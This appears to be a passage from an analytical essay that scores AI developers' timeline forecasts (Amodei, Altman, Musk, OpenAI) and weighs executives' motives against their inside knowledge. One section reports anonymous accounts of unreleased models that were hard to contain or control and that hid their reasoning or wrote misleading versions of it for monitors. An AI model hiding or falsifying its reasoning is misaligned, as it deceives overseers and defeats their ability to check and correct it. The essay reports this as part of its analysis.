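| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

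Greenblatt didn't expect this to happen. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers sped up about 1.75 times, and he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, mainly because existing trends pointed to a later date. If AI kept taking on longer software tasks at the same rate, by the end of 2026 it would complete 16-hour test tasks about half the time, which is far from replacing research engineers.

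Beating the trend by enough would probably take a breakthrough in algorithms, and he thought breakthroughs of that size happened about once a decade. He also expected AI to be slow to gain the last few skills needed for full automation. He thought that even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

The choice between "expect" and "could" affects how much anyone should learn from the result. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, Greenblatt will have given that outcome a probability of 94%. A forecaster who gave arrival a 50% chance will have given it only 50%, so the result would favour Greenblatt's forecast by a factor of about 1.9. Against a forecaster who gave arrival a 25% chance, the factor would be only 1.25, which is very weak evidence. Arrival by that date would be much more informative, favouring the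 50% forecast over Greenblatt's by about eight to one and the 25% forecast by about four to one.

### How the milestones turned out

Anthropic came close to meeting the March milestone. Greenblatt's best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, was that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research engineers about 1.75 times. He had low confidence in the figure, but he had expected that level in December. By his own estimate, then, progress was about eight months ahead of his forecast and only slightly behind the schedule he had written for Anthropic.

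The available estimates for June fall on both sides of the target. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain in April, based on a staff survey, but Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this meant a true fourfold speed-up. In July, Kwa (2026), at METR, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagreed.

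Staff surveys are a poor way to settle this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey provided little evidence because of problems such as the sample size and the framing of the questions. "Sped up" can also mean several things. In its own May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people who use AI for extra tasks of little value can be much faster without being much more useful.

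The best evidence for September comes from METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its staff must have sped up by more than that, since progress also depends on computing power. Greenblatt published a formula in April under which staff must speed up about 5.3 times to double the pace of progress. Cotra estimates a staff speed-up of perhaps 10 times, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

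These figures would meet the September target, but they depend heavily on the starting number. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the method. Greenblatt's formula gives a staff speed-up of only about 1.3 times at the bottom of that range. It gives about 3.7 times if the starting number is 1.7, the share of the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

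The task-length half of the milestones is harder to check, because it refers to a random sample of the engineering tasks inside a company, and nobody has published a test that uses such a sample. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

AI completed large software tasks with easily checked results earlier than Greenblatt's timeline, which had AI doing projects like rewriting a major compiler from scratch in October or November 2026. In the spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he described a compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself. He estimated that AI could already complete about half of such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. But AI still showed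 poor judgement on work that was harder to check, and no public evidence shows that any company had automated nearly all of its research engineering by early December.

Comparing the whole path with *AI 2027* gives mixed results. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, progress would need to run about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, at a level the scenario reaches around April 2027. Greenblatt's compressed timeline reaches that level around the start of December 2026. On this measure, Anthropic was roughly on the schedule that Greenblatt had considered very unlikely.

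### Revised forecasts

Greenblatt wrote down in advance how he would revise his forecast, which makes it harder for a forecaster to explain away a surprise. If engineers were about three times as fast by June 2026 and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. He would put the probability at 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031.

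Greenblatt revised his forecast before June. In the spring post, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. New models had repeatedly beaten his expectations. He had also expected AI to handle easily checked tasks about four times as long as those in METR's standard tests, but the actual ratio seemed to be about 20, possibly well over 100. His median date was still early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

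Those revisions came before METR's November assessment, which led Lifland and colleagues to give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If such AI arrived in October 2027, the prediction on Anthropic's web page would be wrong and the one in its submission would be right.

Anthropic's leaders have also worded their predictions differently since 2025. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 prediction was still the company's view. In May 2026, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had reluctantly come to believe that AI research would be completely automated in the present era. In June, Amodei gave a conditional estimate that works out to mid-2027 to mid-2028, so his new window opens at about Greenblatt's deadline for the old prediction.

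### How a defender of Anthropic could object

Greenblatt used the web page's shorter window and assumed a probability of around 50%, though he discussed the submission's weaker wording in a footnote. A defender could say he should have tested the submission instead. Under its wording, Anthropic gave something like a one-in-four chance and has until the end of 2027. That is a reasonable objection to calling the submission false in July 2027, but it doesn't apply to the web page, which Anthropic also published under its own name.

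The three tests are also open to challenge. Anthropic described a system with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner, but no single Nobel Prize winner could run a whole AI company's research. Greenblatt considers whether Amodei was leaving out the variety of thinking found in a large organisation, but rejects this reading because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The submission uses the same phrase, which supports him. His office-work test has weaker support because it relies on the millions of fast copies described in Amodei's essay, and the submission doesn't mention them.

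Part of the prediction might already count as fulfilled under easier tests. Amodei's essay gives proving unsolved theorems as one example of what powerful AI could do, and according to Planned Obsolescence, AI had proved dozens by mid-2026. But Anthropic's definition requires this level of ability in most disciplines, and the ability to work alone for days or weeks, so success in mathematics meets only a small part of it.

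The milestones are the easiest part to dispute, because Anthropic never endorsed them. Greenblatt assumed that the company expected fairly smooth progress along a path like the one in *AI 2027*. If Anthropic instead expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027, missing the June or December milestone would be little evidence against its prediction. Greenblatt had asked for the company's own milestones, but the only ones he could find were Amodei's forecasts of how much code AI would be writing by late 2025 and early 2026.

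## Scoring the predictions that have come due

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI extends into 2027, but several other developer forecasts have already come due. Most concern software or mathematics, where AI has improved fastest, so even a good record on them would be weak evidence that forecasts about robots or jobs are reliable.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering "50%" every time.

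Developers rarely give probabilities for their predictions, so whoever scores the predictions has to assign them. The scores below treat "likely" and "probably" as 70% and "plausible" as 50%. Other choices are defensible and change the results. For example, a failed forecast scores 0.49 at 70% but 0.64 at 80%.

The other method divides the actual waiting time by the predicted one. If a developer expects something in six months and it takes a year, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means it came early. This method works for predictions that don't state a probability, but it treats "may" and "will" alike, and until the event happens it gives only a minimum for the ratio.

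The two methods can favour different forecasters. In 2024, the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The forecast appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, a scored list of forecasts by developers, researchers and commentators. No model solved any of the problems that year, so McLau's Brier score is 0.36, while a sceptic who said 1% would have scored 0.0001. But a later OpenAI model solved one in September 2026, so McLau was wrong about the wait by less than a factor of two, and anyone who had expected it to take decades was much further off.

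### Amodei's forecast about code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by 10 September at the latest. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) treats the forecast as covering all code, and his reference to "the world" in which AI does this supports that reading. In October 2025 he defended the forecast on narrower grounds, telling Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

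Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* accepts the narrower reading and still concludes that the forecast was probably wrong. It estimates that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% with single-use scripts included, but few people would have understood Amodei to mean those.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026. That was 14 months after Amodei's forecast, which gave six months as the upper limit, and the figure still doesn't show that the share had reached 90%.

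This measure may be slightly unfair to him. Anthropic can't trace every line to its source, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude come from other automatic tools rather than people. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, had already put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%" in January 2026. If Cherny was right, the ratio is at most 1.8. The May figure is better evidence because it comes from a count of merged lines, while Cherny's comes from a post on X.

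Amodei was right about the direction, and the change was very large. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits. A forecaster who had assumed the share would stay low would have been much further off than Amodei in May 2026. Redwood Research reads his words as a probability of about 65% that AI's share would reach 90% within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42.

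The twelve-month claim is harder to score because of the word "may". Daring Fireball returned to it a year later in *Claim Chowder* (2026), expecting it to look laughable, but concluded that Amodei's only error was to oversimplify. *2025 in AI predictions* is harsher about the 90% claim, calling it "false in the relevant sense" and arguing that the number of lines of code is a poor measure.

That objection would also have limited the forecast's significance if it had come true. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value, and Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive. Amodei said in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how its parts fit together and whether the design is secure. Fore's headline, by contrast, presented the forecast as a warning about jobs.

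### OpenAI's research intern

When OpenAI announced its targets in October 2025, Pachocki described a system that would have the abilities of a research intern and significantly speed up human research, according to The Decoder. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the target. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

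OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen this definition afterwards to suit the result. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, which is close to the September wording.

But the definition has no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. OpenAI reported that, over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than those in the definition. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

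These figures show that OpenAI built something more limited than the word "intern" may suggest, but not that it missed its target, since human interns need help too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes a set of agents that do bounded tasks after people decide what needs doing.

OpenAI therefore met the target on time by its own definition and measurements, with a waiting ratio of about 1. The prediction deserves little credit as a forecast, because Altman had said only that success was "plausible". If that is read as a 50% probability, the Brier score would have been 0.25 whether OpenAI succeeded or failed.

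### Altman on agents and new ideas

In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. In June, he wrote that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived.

In October 2025, people still found agents too unreliable to use for anything, according to Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* That changed in December, when tens of thousands of programmers began to report that they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone on substantial projects. The first half of Altman's forecast came true for programmers in the last weeks of 2025, which left almost no time that year for the second half, about what companies produce, to come true.

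His next forecast was much more accurate. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out "novel insights". He didn't define the phrase, but mathematics is a fair test because a proof is either right or wrong and specialists can judge whether its ideas are new.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

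For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but the corresponding term in Erdős's construction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to matter for this problem. The number theorist Arul Shankar said it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.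 OpenAI chose which mathematicians saw the result early, so they may not be representative, but they were putting their own reputations behind these judgements.

More famous problems were solved over the following six months. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, he used it to show that the six-dimensional sphere has what mathematicians call a complex structure. Quanta Magazine quotes one specialist's complaint that the paper was very badly written. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. This was the Millennium Prize problem that was solved too late for McLau's prediction.

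On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude and released it as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Three months earlier, Anthropic had described an attempt in which Claude improved a related result but could not resolve the hypothesis.

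It isn't always clear how much credit AI deserves. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working with Alpöge on a problem related to Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI began working on its proof after learning of their method. OpenAI denies this, according to Scientific American. The dispute doesn't affect whether Altman's forecast came true, because the unit distance result is enough to satisfy it. A general-purpose model produced that proof without human help. The forecast came true seven months before its deadline, with a waiting ratio of 0.6 and a Brier score of 0.09.

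These results would not meet the standard Hassabis set at Davos in January 2026. He said AI would also have to come up with its own breakthrough conjectures, which he called "much harder" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). All the 2026 results answer questions that people had already asked.

### Musk's deadline and Amodei's next one

Musk's March 2024 forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates it "mostly false" and adds that it is difficult to judge because AI is much better at some things than at others. Musk effectively conceded this in January 2026 by giving a new date for the same milestone. The forecast's Brier score is 0.49, and its waiting ratio was already above 1.5 by December 2026.

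He has a second deadline on 31 December 2026. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive "next year for sure". Taken literally, "for sure" means 100%, so the prediction would score 1, the worst possible Brier score, if it failed. He has also missed dates for robots.

Amodei's newer forecast about programmers is also close to its deadline. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to Kahn. Fortune reported a weaker claim, that the industry "may be just six to twelve months away" from AI doing most or all of that work. Both versions come due by late January 2027 at the latest.

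Kahn's version will almost certainly prove false. Anthropic's staff use AI for programming as heavily as almost anyone, and in May 2026 they were still choosing the goals and reviewing the results. Human review had become a bottleneck because Claude was producing code faster than people could check it. There is a case that the weaker version holds for Anthropic itself. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May, up from about 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

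### Forecasts that were too slow

Developers sometimes expect too little. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones "in 2028 and beyond". The unit distance result came six and a half months after the forecast, and the start of 2028 was about 26 months after it, so the waiting ratio is 0.25. OpenAI hadn't ruled out an earlier date, but "very small" would not have led readers to expect AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Altman's looser forecast, made five months before OpenAI's, was a better guide.

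Other developer forecasts have been right. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By about March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was succeeding half the time, METR's standard, on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR's measure is how long a person would need rather than how long the model works, so it differs slightly from what Schrittwieser predicted.

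Sceptics have also made predictions that turned out wrong. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin also recalls that people kept predicting AI progress was about to hit a wall. Instead, on an index that combines about 40 benchmarks, progress was steady from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster after that.

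Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, did better because his prediction was specific. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a list of difficult tasks for AI, and Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun says that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence. That prediction has no deadline, so LeCun runs less risk of being proved wrong than Musk does.

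### Avoiding a list of famous misses

People are much more likely to remember a bold forecast that failed than a dull one that came true, so a collection of well-known predictions will make forecasters look worse than they are. Most of the forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions* that had come due overestimated progress, but the list comes with a warning that the people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect the most from AI.

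The remedy is to set the questions in advance and score every answer. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

Epoch AI, a research group, helped to score a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. The median forecasts were very close on some tests. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model reached 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised total of $16 billion by the end of the year, when the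 actual figure was $30.4 billion.

These forecasters were not typical of the public, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they still guessed too low on revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so skill at forecasting next year's test scores doesn't indicate who is right about when the machines will arrive.

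### What a handful of cases can show

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict | Waiting ratio | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | Above 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Half right | About 1 for programmers | Not scored ("may") |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | About 2.3 at Anthropic | 0.42 |
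| OpenAI: research intern | September 2026 | Met, by its own measure | About 1 | 0.25 |
| Altman: novel insights | End of 2026 | Met | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI: more significant discoveries | 2028 and beyond | Too slow | 0.25 | Not scored (no end date) |
| Amodei: developers' work replaced | Late January 2027 | Open, unlikely | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The four Brier scores average 0.31, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. Amodei's forecast could be counted as true on the grounds that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, including throwaway scripts. His score would then fall to 0.12 and the average to 0.24, slightly better than answering "50%" every time.

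Two misses out of four could also be bad luck. A forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time will still miss at least two out of four about 35% of the time. That figure holds only if the forecasts are independent, but these all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so they will tend to succeed or fail together.

The waiting ratios run from 0.25 to about 2.3, so the errors went in both directions. The forecasts that were too early predicted when AI would take over most of a kind of work or surpass people in general. The one that was much too late predicted when AI would solve hard problems whose answers a computer can check. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on very few cases.

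One forecast about code is far too little evidence to justify using its ratio of 2.3 to correct other forecasts. Applying that ratio to Amodei's June 2026 estimate for powerful AI would move the far end from mid-2028 to early 2031. His own account of his record also suggests a wide margin, however. He told Patel in a later interview that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". For a forecast of one or two years, an error of that size is as long as the forecast period itself.

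## Allowing for the speaker's motives and inside knowledge

Too few of AI developers' forecasts have reached their target dates to show how far to trust the next one, so people often judge the speaker instead. AI executives can gain from predicting short timelines, but they have also seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

### Why executives might give short dates

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) notes that short timelines help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thinks warnings serve the same purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to run makes the public dependent on that company. Axios called "in just a few years" a convenient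 forecast, because most people will have forgotten it by then and the company can make it again.

Short timelines may also attract staff who want to be present for the breakthrough, and draw the attention of politicians who might otherwise leave the subject to their successors. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI able to build its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, the company had confidentially filed for a share sale the week before, and some observers suspected hype. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

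Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, offered Barfield an explanation that doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. People who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers expect AGI within five years and are five times as likely as the rest to join a frontier developer. That group would then make up 36% of the developer's researchers, even though nobody learned anything by joining. Executives there could be completely sincere, and hear their colleagues agree every day, without having better evidence than anyone else.

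The same selection effect applies to the sceptics. Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield presents this as the majority view among academics, but people who doubt current approaches are more likely to stay in universities.

### Do the incentives explain the dates?

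Anthropic's investors were probably watching its sales rather than Amodei's timeline. His earliest date for powerful AI slipped from 2026 to mid-2027, and over the same period Anthropic became the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. If investors had backed the company because of the date, they should have lost interest when it slipped. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter.

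If sales persuade investors, a company may lose little when its dates slip, but it also gains little from short dates, which weakens the incentive argument. Short dates probably matter more when the share price depends on distant growth. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public. That is about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for future sales.

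Hassabis's dates for AGI are later than Amodei's for powerful AI, partly because their definitions differ. Their incentives also differ, since Google can fund its AI work from its other businesses, while Anthropic has relied on outside investors. Altman and Musk, who have also raised large sums for AI from outside investors, tend to give short dates, while Zuckerberg, who can draw on Meta's advertising income, has given none for superintelligence. Incentives could explain this pattern, but so could selection, because people who are sure a breakthrough is close have more reason to start a company, and five companies are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

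Neither explanation fits every case. Brin and Hassabis worked for the same company and were on the same stage when they gave different answers about 2030. Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, which a company trying to make a breakthrough sound imminent would have little reason to publish.

Looking at when a speaker's views changed can also help. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that beat people with PhDs at difficult science questions in their own fields. A few weeks later, Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. He may have been reacting to o3's results. But OpenAI also announced Stargate, a data-centre project costing more than $100 billion, in January 2025, so the timing is equally consistent with a sales pitch.

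Companies also have reasons to sound cautious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to impress Wall Street with their growth while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. A prediction of Nobel-level AI by 2027 may please investors and alarm regulators, so we can't tell just from knowing that executives have motives whether their dates are too early or too late.

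### What people inside the companies can see

The gap between what developers know and what outsiders know varies from month to month. In August 2026, Anthropic described a system, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily but that the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one between two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. An outsider who had studied Anthropic's best public models would have known only a little less than its staff about what AI could do.

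By November the gap seems to have been much wider. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

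Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

These accounts are anonymous and concern control more than dates. They do weaken Kersting's theory that fear is a sales strategy, because employees who complain about their own executives are not helping to sell anything. Mills also wrote that the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. If so, neither company secretly had a superintelligence in late November.

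Seeing the latest model should help someone forecast the next few months, but older research gives less reason to trust experts about distant dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed considerably, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often said that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

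Armstrong and Sotala found that expertise made no visible difference to the dates people predicted for human-level AI, and they had theoretical reasons to expect this. Experts develop good judgement in fields where they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years must wait that long to find out. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the study could not show whether experts' predictions for later dates would prove more accurate. Unlike most of those forecasters, Amodei and Altman have working systems to study and can soon learn whether a two-year forecast was wrong.

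### Spending, resignations and calls for limits

Anyone can name a date without risking anything, so actions that put money at risk are better evidence of what people believe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand.

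Anthropic would not sign such contracts if it expected AI to stall, but the contracts don't show that it expects powerful AI in 2027. If its revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would take in about $185 billion over the following year, and large purchases of computing power would make sense even if its models never matched a Nobel Prize winner. Anthropic has also admitted that it once bought too little computing power. It may have privately expected less than it said publicly, or it may have expected rapid progress but been unable to risk buying a year too early. Much of the money at stake also belongs to investors rather than to the executives who make the forecasts.

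Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his own equity when he resigned in September 2026. He had been there four months and his shares would have vested in two more, as Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He denied that this was a publicity stunt, and said that many executives toned down their language in the press while expressing fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

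According to Fortune (2026), Marks, another researcher who spoke out, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they see more evidence, or because the people who take the technology most seriously stay longest. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about the end of the decade. Colleagues who share the same information and talk every day can't independently confirm his view.

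Executives give up little by asking for limits on their own work that don't yet exist, even though they appear to be speaking against their interests. Altman called Pachocki's proposal for such limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in multiple countries stopped under the same conditions, so it would give up nothing unless the others accepted. Nolan also reported that in February the company had dropped its promise not to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic later delayed training a model so that it could improve security, which is better evidence of sincerity because the company gave up time while its competitors kept working.

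### Interviews and securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement. Buyers can sue over a materially misleading statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so executives have more reason to be careful in a filing than on a podcast. But the government doesn't vouch for the contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

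*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". But Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger and made Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Amodei has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

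Anthropic was bolder about timing in the filing than in its June essay, where it had written that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable". On 2 November it amended the filing to add that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, and wrote that no current model had crossed the threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also admitted that it had been slow to notice earlier accelerations.

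This is good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but it is not a forecast of powerful AI. The threshold concerns how fast models improve, and the filing's "may" is weaker than Amodei's statement in June that powerful AI is "likely" if scaling laws hold.

Legal liability doesn't guarantee neutral wording either. Companies have good reason to list any risk that might occur, because investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company left out than over one that never arrived. But The State of AI, a website covering the industry, argued that if Anthropic described the danger as its own staff do, it would give lawyers and short sellers material to use against it. If it said much less, Hubinger's public statements would contradict the filing. AI that improves itself is also part of what Anthropic is selling. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan depends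 on it, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### How much to discount a motivated forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of powerful AI within two years, and then hears an executive predict it. If executives would make that prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the probability to 69%. If their motives would raise the 10% figure to 60%, the probability should rise only to 27%. If their motives would lead them to make the prediction equally often whether it was true or false, it would be worthless as evidence, and the probability should stay at 20% rather than fall.

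Salvaggio objects that Anthropic commissioned METR's November assessment of the company and withheld the most useful evidence from publication shortly before selling shares. These objections are good reasons to want a second assessment, but they don't identify a mistake in the first. The blogger invertedpassion (*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, 2026) raises similar concerns about the redactions and the share sale, then examines how AI agents help to train new models and concludes that a crude form of self-improvement has already begun.

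A speaker's motive is a reason to judge the claim by evidence that the speaker neither produced nor selected. It doesn't show that the claim is false. Anthropic had plenty to gain from announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone with a suitable computer could check the proof.

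## Comparing the dates with measured progress and outside forecasts

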